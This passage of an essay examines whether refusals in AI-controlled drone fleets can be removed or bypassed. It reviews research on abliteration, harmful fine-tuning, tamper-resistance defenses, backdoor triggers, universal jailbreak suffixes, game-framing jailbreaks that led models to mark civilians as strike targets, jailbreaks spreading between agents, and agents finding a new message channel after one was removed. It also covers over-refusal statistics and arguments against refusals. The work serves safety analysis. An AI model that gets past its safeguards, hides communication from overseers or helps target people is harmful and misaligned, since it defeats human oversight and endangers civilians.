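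Deeper refusals can also help a model resist retraining, but the protection weakens as retraining continues. Zhang and colleagues retrained a Llama 3.1 model on 100 harmful examples, with and without a defense based on this idea. After five passes through the examples, the model answered 95.5% of harmful requests without the defense and 4.6% with it. After twenty passes, the protected model answered 26.4%. Three other defenses also weakened with more retraining, and all of them weakened when the training data was harmless mathematics and programming too.

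The researchers then proposed a method that removes from each weight adjustment whatever part conflicts with the safety training. It uses the same kind of projection as abliteration, but to protect refusals. In their tests, it preserved nearly all of the original safety. But such defenses work only if the person doing the retraining turns them on. A supplier could build one into its service, and a careful maintenance team could use one to avoid removing refusals by accident, but a technician who has the weights and wants the refusals gone would leave it out.

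Tamper resistance is a more ambitious goal, because the safeguard has to survive retraining by someone who wants to defeat it. In one method, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tune during safety training, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack has less effect. Another method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that training the model towards harmful answers also damages its general abilities. This would be useful in a drone, because tampering would make the drone useless instead of obedient.

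In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker could get around both methods without retraining. They used abliteration and also tried supplying the first words of a compliant reply. Neither attack involves training, so neither triggers a defense built to resist it. Abliteration was more effective. On one test, it raised the share of harmful requests answered by an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

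These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas a technician has to choose one set of weights for the whole fleet. When the researchers chose a single version in advance, the success rates were 58% with SEAM and 6% with TAR on the same test, and 84% and 30% on a second test. So SEAM failed by either standard, while TAR was a real obstacle to this particular edit.

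TAR is not yet a dependable safeguard. Earlier work found that small changes to the retraining could defeat such defenses, and an attacker can try many variations and keep whichever works. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist abliteration, but this cut the success of their attacks by only 10% to 20%. The safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions, which would give a military buyer a reason to ask for a model without them.

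### Repair can be as cheap as removal

The fragility of safety training also has a benefit, because the model keeps most of what it needs to refuse. Guo and colleagues left a weakened model's weights unchanged and started its replies with a refusal-like phrase, which halved the share of harmful requests it answered.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, January 2026) repairs the weights with a single example. The researchers first removed the refusals of three open models with 100 harmful examples. They then retrained each model on one harmful request paired with a refusal. An algorithm had picked this pair from 256 candidates.

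| Model | Harmful requests answered originally | After harmful retraining | After repair with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Each repaired model refused slightly more than it had before the attack. In related tests, a repair took a minute or two of computing and left performance on other tasks almost unchanged. It also worked on GPT-4.1, a closed model. Harmless database training had raised that model's rate from zero to 12.4%, and a repair with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts, brought it back to zero.

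A fleet with several variants of one model might not need a separate repair for each. Han and Takahashi computed one safety correction from a base model and added it to models that other people had derived from that base. On the Llama models, the correction raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the models had lost. On the Qwen models, gains in safety came with more needless refusals and a greater loss of ability.

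But a fleet usually gets repaired only after someone notices the problem, and an attacker can make it hard to notice. In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse as usual unless a request contained a few secret words. The model answered 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary safety test and 63.3% when the secret words were present. A drone with this kind of hidden trigger could pass an inspection and still fire on the crowd once it received the secret words.

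The one-example repair also worked against hidden triggers. Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger in each of their three models, which then answered between 82% and 93% of harmful requests that contained it. After the repair, they answered between 0% and 18%. A force could apply such a repair after every update as a precaution, without finding or even suspecting a trigger. This would be an easy way to deal with accidents and with tampering by a junior technician or an outsider.

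Quick repair would do much less against the person in charge of updates. Removal and repair are both quick, so the drones follow whichever change came last, and someone who controls the updates can make sure theirs is last. That person needs the refusals gone only long enough to carry out one order, and a repair an hour later does not help the crowd. Quick repair is therefore most valuable alongside independent checks on updates before they reach the drones.

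### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Retraining and weight edits work so well because the model already has the abilities it refuses to use. A developer could try to keep a model from learning those abilities by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, so that an attacker who removed the refusals would gain little. Yang and colleagues recommended this filtering in 2023 as one way to protect open models.

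Lermen and colleagues thought this suggestion might help somewhat, but objected that it doesn't deal with abilities that have both good and bad uses. Much of the skill in hacking, for example, is skill in programming, which most developers want their models to have. Lermen and colleagues also knew of no technique that could provably remove a dangerous ability without damaging the rest of the model.

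The objection is especially strong for weapons, because the dangerous ability is what the buyer is paying for. An armed drone has to find, follow and hit people, and it needs the same skills to attack an enemy soldier, which may be lawful, as to attack a protester, which is not. The attacks differ in who the target is and why someone gave the order, so leaving out training data about weapons cannot make a drone able to do one but not the other. If anything, a drone that had learned less about civilians and the laws of war would be worse at telling the two apart.

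Filtering could do more for fleets that nobody means to arm. Processing permits for a ministry doesn't require knowing how to track a person through a city or break into a phone. If the developer had left that material out of the model's training, a controller who removed its refusals would still have to train it for the new task or find another model. That would take more data and time than removing refusals, and probably the help of more people.

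## Can one input make every copy comply?

An outsider who cannot change a model's weights, such as a hacker who has broken into the drones' radio link, could still use a jailbreak. Many published jailbreaks are text that an attacker adds to a forbidden request. If one such text worked on every drone that received it, a single broadcast could have the same effect as the technician's software update.

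### Many requests, many models or many copies

A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, and a jailbreak transfers if it also works on other models. Someone attacking a fleet needs an input that works on every copy of one model, whatever each drone has already seen and been told. The input doesn't strictly need to be universal or to transfer.

Researchers have studied universality and transfer much more than this. A typical test puts hundreds of requests to one model, each in a fresh conversation, whereas a test for fleets would put one order to the same model in hundreds of different situations. In November 2026, the industry's Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores how much ability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how many kinds of task it covers, and how easy it is to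 deploy and to discover. None of the four scores is specifically about different copies of one model.

The existing research is still useful because an input that works across many requests or models probably doesn't depend much on the details of its context.

### The first universal suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) reported short strings of text, called suffixes, that made models comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Suffixes usually look like gibberish to a person. One suffix for the small open model Vicuna 7B worked on 98 of 100 requests that had not been used to make it. A suffix for Llama 2 7B worked on 84 of 100.

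The researchers then took suffixes made on open models and tried them on commercial models whose weights they had never seen, using 388 harmful requests:

| Model | Requests answered without a suffix | With one suffix | With at least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
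| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 figures are somewhat inflated because the model's answers varied between runs, and the researchers counted a success if the model complied in any of eight answers.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned partly from ChatGPT's answers. If so, jailbreaks transfer best between similar models, and copies of the same model are identical. A 2024 comparison by Arditi and colleagues fits this explanation. The open model Qwen 7B complied with 73.3% of a standard set of harmful requests when given a suffix made for it, and with 48.4% when given a suffix made on other models.

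But small changes to the text could greatly affect the success rate. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one, the rate rose to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell to 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the longer input. One of the researchers also reworded the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all then succeeded.

Later work gives more reason to doubt that a jailbreak for one situation will work in another. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested whether suffixes made for one harmful request would work on others. On Mistral 7B they did so 30% to 36% of the time, and one unusually general suffix worked on 93.1% of other requests. On Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, the rate was below 1%. This is consistent with the 98% that Zou and colleagues reported for Vicuna, because they had made their suffix for 25 requests together. But an attacker who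 had tested an input on only one drone, in one situation, would have little reason to trust it on the rest.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the data a model reads, which can transfer to other models, from attacks on its internal representations, which fail to transfer. Copies of one model share their internal representations, so the second kind of attack could work on a whole fleet even if it worked on no other model.

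### What a suffix does inside the model

A suffix added to a prompt can have much the same effect as a weight edit. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that the small model Qwen 1.8B refused, and ran each one as written, with a suffix known to bypass refusal, and with random text of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present for the plain requests and for those with random text, but the working suffix weakened it to about the level seen for harmless requests.

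To find out why, the researchers looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that determine which earlier tokens the current token takes information from. Normally these eight heads took much of their information from the harmful request. When the suffix was added, they took it from the suffix instead, so less information about the request reached the part of the model that produces refusals.

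Every copy in a fleet has the same eight heads with the same weights, so if the suffix draws attention away from the order in one drone, it will do the same in any other with the same context. A different context might give the heads something else to attend to, and nobody has published a measurement of how much that would matter.

Arditi and colleagues studied only one small model and one suffix, so other jailbreaks may work differently. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that some persuasive requests changed the model's signal of harm itself. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the refusal direction to study when a suffix that works on one model also works on another, and links this transfer to measurable features of the models' activations.

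### How well the strongest models resist

The suffixes of 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but universal jailbreaks still matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced models. It found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

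The effort needed to jailbreak some models has risen sharply. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute credits this to better safety training, additional monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Progress was much slower for other kinds of request and for open models. More capable models did not resist attacks better in general, and capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness.

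Added classifiers can be effective. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers. One monitors the model's activations while it writes and pauses the answer if they resemble those that precede harmful content. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer. Another layer sorts conversations by topic and passes those about biology or hacking to a slower model that reasons about the company's rules. The combined system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of hacking cases in deliberately difficult tests.

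OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found at first let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, that jailbreak worked on none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours, and expected more testing to find others. Unlike real attackers, its testers could read the safety model's reasoning and see how the classifiers labeled each message.

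A test by the nonprofit FAR.AI gives a better idea of what an attacker could do without such access. It ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques against each of four models, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

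| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand FAR.AI's attacks and still fail the UK AI Security Institute's tests because FAR.AI used only known techniques, whereas the institute's experts developed new ones. In February 2026, the institute also introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A hostile state could presumably afford that kind of work, and $14,200 would be trivial for it.

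The models themselves have also become more resistant to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training techniques and says it also holds over longer tasks. But OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline in its next release, the GPT-6.2 models, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

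### Would the same classifiers protect a drone?

These defenses work best when the harm is visible in the text. Instructions for making anthrax are dangerous whoever reads them, so a classifier can learn to recognize them. A drone's output might be only a command to fire at a set of coordinates, which doesn't show whether the target is an enemy gun or a protester. The British institute notes that misuse may be easier to block in categories with few harmless uses. Misuse of an armed drone may be harder to block because its lawful and unlawful attacks look so alike.

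False alarms are another drawback of classifiers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz estimated that about 5% of a user's ordinary requests triggered the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. A chatbot user can rephrase the question or accept an answer from a weaker model, but a commander whose drones stopped during one lawful task in twenty would have a strong reason to have the classifier turned off.

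### Robots that take orders from language models

Jailbreaks can also change what machines do physically. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues attacked three systems in which a language model chose the actions: a self-driving model, a wheeled research vehicle that used GPT-4o to plan, and a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The tasks they tried included colliding with people, spying on them and carrying a bomb to a chosen place. Their automated method, RoboPAIR, often succeeded on every task. They had only an ordinary user's access to the robot dog.

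So a refusal to cause physical harm can be as easy to get around as a refusal to write about it, at least in models of that period. But the researchers' method generated a new input for each task, and they attacked one robot at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single input would have worked on many robot dogs in different streets.

### Why some drones might still refuse

The attacker's message has to reach every drone. Some may be out of radio range, and others may accept only orders with a valid digital signature. A hacker might therefore reach only part of the fleet, but a president who gives the orders doesn't have this problem.

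Differences in context are harder to assess. The best evidence that a jailbreak can work across changing contexts comes from AI agents, which take many steps and read new material at each one. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks with many steps. An input that keeps working as an agent's context fills up with computer code might also work on drones with different camera views, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

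Long tasks also give a model more chances to refuse. If a jailbroken agent had a 95% chance of complying at each step, independently of the others, its chance of completing 50 steps would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. OpenAI relies partly on this effect, since serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and the effort would grow rapidly for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each. But a model controlling a drone over a crowd may need to comply with only one forbidden step, because flying there and pointing a camera look harmless.

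Chance can also make copies respond differently to the same input, because the software running a language model may pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. Zou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 always choose the most likely token, so their 47.4% is the share of requests it complied with, not the share of a fleet that would obey. With that setting, a thousand copies given identical inputs would almost certainly all comply with any one order or all refuse it.

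If the software picks tokens at random, some drones may comply while others refuse. Suppose each of a thousand drones independently has a 90% chance of complying. The chance that they all comply is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, but about 900 would fire. That is enough for the attacker, because the crowd is safe only if nearly all the drones refuse. Repeating the message would also help the attacker. If a drone had a 30% chance of complying on each independent try, the chance that it would comply at least once in ten tries would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

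Repeated attempts are easier to notice, however. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at the institute who sent an unnamed chatbot thousands of automated prompts before it gave them instructions for making anthrax. If a fleet reported every refused order to an independent monitor, this kind of attack would raise an alarm long before it succeeded. An attacker with a private copy of the model could avoid this by testing prompts on the copy and sending the fleet only the one that worked.

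Finally, the effect is temporary, so a drone that clears its memory after each mission will go back to refusing.

### When units share instructions or messages

A shared system prompt removes several of these obstacles. If every drone loads the same prompt from a central server when it starts, an attacker who can write to that server needs to insert the jailbreak only once. The jailbreak then reaches every drone, comes first in every context and returns after each restart. The weights stay the same, so an inspector who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

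Units that exchange messages can spread a jailbreak without a central server. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) demonstrated this in a simulation of up to a million agents, all running the same open model, which could read text and images. The agents chatted in random pairs and saved the images they received to memory. The researchers placed one specially altered image in one agent's memory. The image made agents produce harmful output and pass the image on, and after 27 to 31 rounds of chat it had affected almost all of the million agents.

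This kind of spread is fast because each affected agent becomes a new source. If each passed the image to one new agent per round, the number affected would double every round, and ten rounds would cover a fleet of a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Shared weights also help, because an image that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the next. But the simulated agents were designed to store and forward images. A jailbreak would be much less able to spread among drones that exchanged only positions and fuel levels in a fixed format.

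Agents may also find channels that nobody designed. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that a group of OpenAI's agents left one another messages in an internal database during security testing in 2026. After researchers removed that channel, the agents reportedly found another way to exchange information. The agents wrote these messages themselves, so this was not a jailbreak spreading. But it suggests that a force could not rely on closing the channels it knew about to isolate its units.

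Central control can also speed up the response to a jailbreak. After Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, the US government restricted exports of the model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the model was unavailable for three weeks, although Techzine considered the jailbreak minor. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic could protect every user at once because it controls the servers that run the model. Drones that carry their own copies of a model would stay vulnerable until a fix reached each of them, and those out of contact would get it last.

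## Do military AI models refuse, and are their refusals being removed?

A drone that finds targets with an ordinary vision model has no trained refusals to remove. Developers train the model on correctly labelled pictures. It takes a camera image and returns boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.92", and guidance software steers the drone towards the chosen box. The model has no output that means "I won't", and its input doesn't include who gave the order or why. If it labels an ambulance as a truck, that is a recognition error rather than a failure to refuse.

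In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have fielded some kind of autonomous weapon since the early 1980s. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes a more recent case, first reported by The New York Times, in which a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage, operators had sent the drone towards the area, and an AI system on board chose what to hit.

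The first premise of the fleet argument is false for weapons like these, because trained refusals don't restrain them. That doesn't make the crowd any safer, since a thousand such drones would fire without anyone altering them first, unless a person or a coded rule outside the model stopped them.

Language models are different because their developers usually train them to refuse. Armed forces now use them for planning, intelligence and command support, so how much their refusals matter depends on how directly they are involved in using weapons.

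### How far language models have moved towards weapons

Much of the military's AI use is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil, which has roughly 3 million users according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Wants to Raw Dog the Latest AI Models*. The platform's version of ChatGPT summarizes policy documents, drafts reports and helps with research.

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

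During the 2026 war with Iran, language models helped to identify and rank targets, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). The Pentagon had used vision models in targeting since 2021. In Rabechault and Zamora's *'A moral red line'?*, the security analyst Jean-Marc Rickli says that American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran, which is one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, but the pace gives some reason to ask, as another analyst does in the same article, whether the people who approve such strikes use their own judgment or only rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations.

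Language models had apparently not taken over the final step by late 2026. 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*, a Ukrainian news report, says, citing the US Congressional Research Service, that the Pentagon does not currently use the most advanced models directly in autonomous weapons. The practical reasons are that a large general model responds slowly and needs more computing power than a small drone can carry. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* also quotes Amodei as saying that such models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

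But a language model can help build a weapon without running on it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on tasks such as engineering a drone to strike a moving target. On some military and intelligence tasks, the models could do what previously only a few highly trained experts could. A refusal can prevent this only when someone asks the model for the software, and the finished program on the drone has no refusals to remove.

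### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

The first known test sets for refusals of military questions come from EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models to the military and so has a commercial interest in the results. For a study that FitzGerald and colleagues at the company published in March 2026, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The main contributor had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans had to write questions that soldiers would really ask, and ask often, but that a model was likely to treat as unsafe.

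The researchers put these questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. The results for seven of them show the range:

| Model | Questions answered | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
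| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |

The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or the model said that it lacked the information.

Military models do refuse, and some refuse nearly everything on this list. EdgeRunner 20B refused almost exactly as often as gpt-oss-20b, the open OpenAI model that the company retrained to make it. Many harmless fine-tunes weaken refusals, but this one evidently didn't. EdgeRunner Medium, which started from a Mistral model, refused only about a third of the questions. The choice of starting model may matter more than the military training, though it is hard to be sure from two examples.

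Small changes in how a model runs can also greatly affect how often it answers. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied immediately and 16.6% when it reasoned first.

These figures don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. When the researchers had other models write 1,500 variations on the questions, nearly every model answered a larger share of them. GPT 5.2, for example, answered 4.2% of the original questions and 15.9% of the variations. The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

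### What it costs to remove the refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues then applied abliteration to EdgeRunner 20B at many strengths and measured how its scores changed on seven general tests and ten sets of questions about military work.

| Version of EdgeRunner 20B | Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0% | none | none |
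| Light edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Stronger edit | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Very strong edit | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Strongest edit | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The light edit raised the share of questions answered by 66.5 percentage points with little damage to the model, but gaining the last few points did much more damage. Past a certain strength, the edit damaged the model so much that it also answered fewer questions. The version that answered 93.1% of the questions scored 24% lower on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft but only 4% lower on a cyber test. The researchers compared individual answers and found that the edited models reasoned at the same length as before but were wrong more often.

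This is some of the most relevant evidence for the fleet argument on how much removing refusals degrades a model, because it comes from a military model tested on military tasks. Removing most refusals did little harm to performance, but removing nearly all of them did more, at least with this model and this method. The lightly edited model still refused 29% of questions, but that protects a fleet less than it might seem to, because every drone running the model would refuse the same questions. A controller with a private copy could test beforehand whether the model would refuse the order to fire.

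The edits also removed refusals that had nothing to do with the military, so a buyer who only wanted answers about explosives would lose many of those refusals too. On a separate set of non-military harmful requests, the model refused about 95% before editing, 57% after the light edit and 10% in the version that answered 93.1% of the veterans' questions.

FitzGerald and colleagues regard abliteration as a stopgap. They consider a 10% to 30% loss of a model's ability unacceptable, and they think the only way to eliminate refusals fully is to train military models without the usual safety examples from the start. They would keep safety behaviors that don't interfere with a mission. EdgeRunner's business is building such models, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the measurements do support it.

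If armed forces followed this advice, nobody would need to tamper with the fleet to remove refusals, because the supplier would have deliberately left them out of all thousand drones before delivery. The developer could still train in a narrower refusal that covered only unlawful orders, but someone would have to ask for it.

### A test of choosing targets

Helping to aim a weapon is quite different from answering a question about one. The evaluation company Vals AI tested 14 commercial models from eight developers on targeting tasks in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

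Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three tasks. In the first, the researchers built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armored vehicles, villagers, journalists and medics, and asked the models to mark targets in images from three kinds of drone. In the second, models surveyed the battlefield from a drone and reported whether people were visible. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the aftermath. The third task used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex.

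*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models named targets as soon as someone asked, and almost all did when told it was for a game. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that mentioning a video game raised the rate for two models that had been more reluctant, from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra.

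The claim that the task is a game is a very simple universal jailbreak. It worked on models from competing companies, and an army could put it in every drone's standing instructions. No classifier blocked any of the researchers' requests, although the same companies run classifiers against requests about biological weapons and hacking.

Seeing casualties did not stop most models. In one survey, GPT-6 Astra visited all 30 locations even though an image of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in one run, but only after it had helped to identify six simulated people, four adults and two small children, for strikes. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* quotes its explanation: "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people." This is closer to what people hope for from a machine conscience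 than refusing a forbidden topic, because the model worked out what its answers were for. But in one test, the same model's refusal rate fell from about 90% to about 20% when the researchers restyled the images to look like game graphics.

Opus 5.5 also marked the Minab school as a target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. A US strike had hit the real school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The test result measures accuracy more than refusal, because even a perfectly reliable refusal to attack schools would not stop a model from targeting one it mistook for a barracks.

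The change between releases may matter most for a fleet, because an ordinary upgrade would have changed how every unit responded, without any attacker. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Vals AI connects the change in Claude to Anthropic's rewritten constitution of January 2026, which dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but much else in the models' training presumably changed too.

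Anthropic and OpenAI replied that such uses break their rules and that they were developing more safeguards. In its test, Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon or ask them to decide on a strike, which it says they typically refuse to do. It also tested commercial models, not the versions that companies supply to the military, which may refuse more or less.

EdgeRunner complains that models refuse too much, while Vals AI complains that they refuse too little. The models were about a year apart, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks may explain more. The veterans wrote their questions to sound dangerous, whereas drawing a box around a person in a photograph resembles the harmless image tasks that models do all the time. This would fit the earlier finding that two models almost stopped refusing weapons questions once the questions became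 multiple choice. Refusals seem to depend much more on how a request looks than on what will happen if the model complies.

### What the Pentagon has asked its suppliers for

A government that buys models can ask the supplier to remove the refusals instead of editing them out itself. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy memo calling for contracts without company-specific restrictions, so that the department could put AI to "any lawful use".

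The Pentagon then wanted the same terms for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" and removed some model-level restrictions. OpenAI also accepted the clause but supplied the public version of ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, so it could still refuse some requests.

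A clause permitting all lawful uses doesn't change a model's weights, so the report about Google and xAI matters more to the argument about fleet-wide removal of refusals. It suggests that suppliers have loosened models for a military customer without any tampering, but it doesn't specify which restrictions they removed or whether they retrained the models, changed the system prompt or weakened the filters.

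Refusals are at issue in a dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One version of the contract, numbered P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document dated February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government approved an expanded version with the same number.

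OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the wording. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft, that the company rejected it, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also describes the document as a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer while the Pentagon looked into it.

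Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for such a model and dispute only whether OpenAI accepted. The request may be less alarming than it sounds. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* points out that the documents don't specify which kinds of request the model should refuse less often. "Minimal refusal rates" could mean answering the veterans' 221 questions or obeying any order.

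Anthropic's earlier work for the Pentagon shows that a military model can keep its refusals. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which draws partly on private sources, describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic adapted for classified networks. It handled classified material better than the ordinary model but still refused some requests, and separate classifiers could block others or flag them for later review. Anthropic's engineers helped to run it. Its refusals evidently did not make it useless, since according to Mowshowitz it was then the only language model in successful use on classified networks.

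Less is publicly known about what has replaced it. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about safeguards against misuse in these contracts. Outsiders therefore can't tell what, if anything, the models now on classified networks refuse to do.

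### The case for models that don't refuse

The military has good reasons to dislike these refusals. Soldiers need to understand explosives to disarm them and terrorist tactics to defend against them, and they may have only seconds to ask. A model that refuses 95% of legitimate questions is of little use for that work. Another concern, raised by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is that the armed forces could come to depend on a company's model and then find that it blocked them in an emergency.

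The problem is worse when unlawful orders are rare. Suppose a model receives 100,000 orders, 100 of them unlawful, and refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse 99 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones, so about ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes, even though this hypothetical model is far better than any in EdgeRunner's test.

Another argument concerns who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the government but not the staff of an AI company. Albergotti argues that people in the military will be held accountable for what happens, so they will probably also decide how to use the technology. The shift between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 strengthens this argument, because if a company can change what an army's AI will do by revising its own principles, it has influence over the use of force that few voters would knowingly give it.

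Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to any use of language models for targeting, because they produce false information and are often right only about half the time. She thinks the argument over company rules overlooks this unreliability. On this view, removing the refusals makes an unsuitable tool easier to use.

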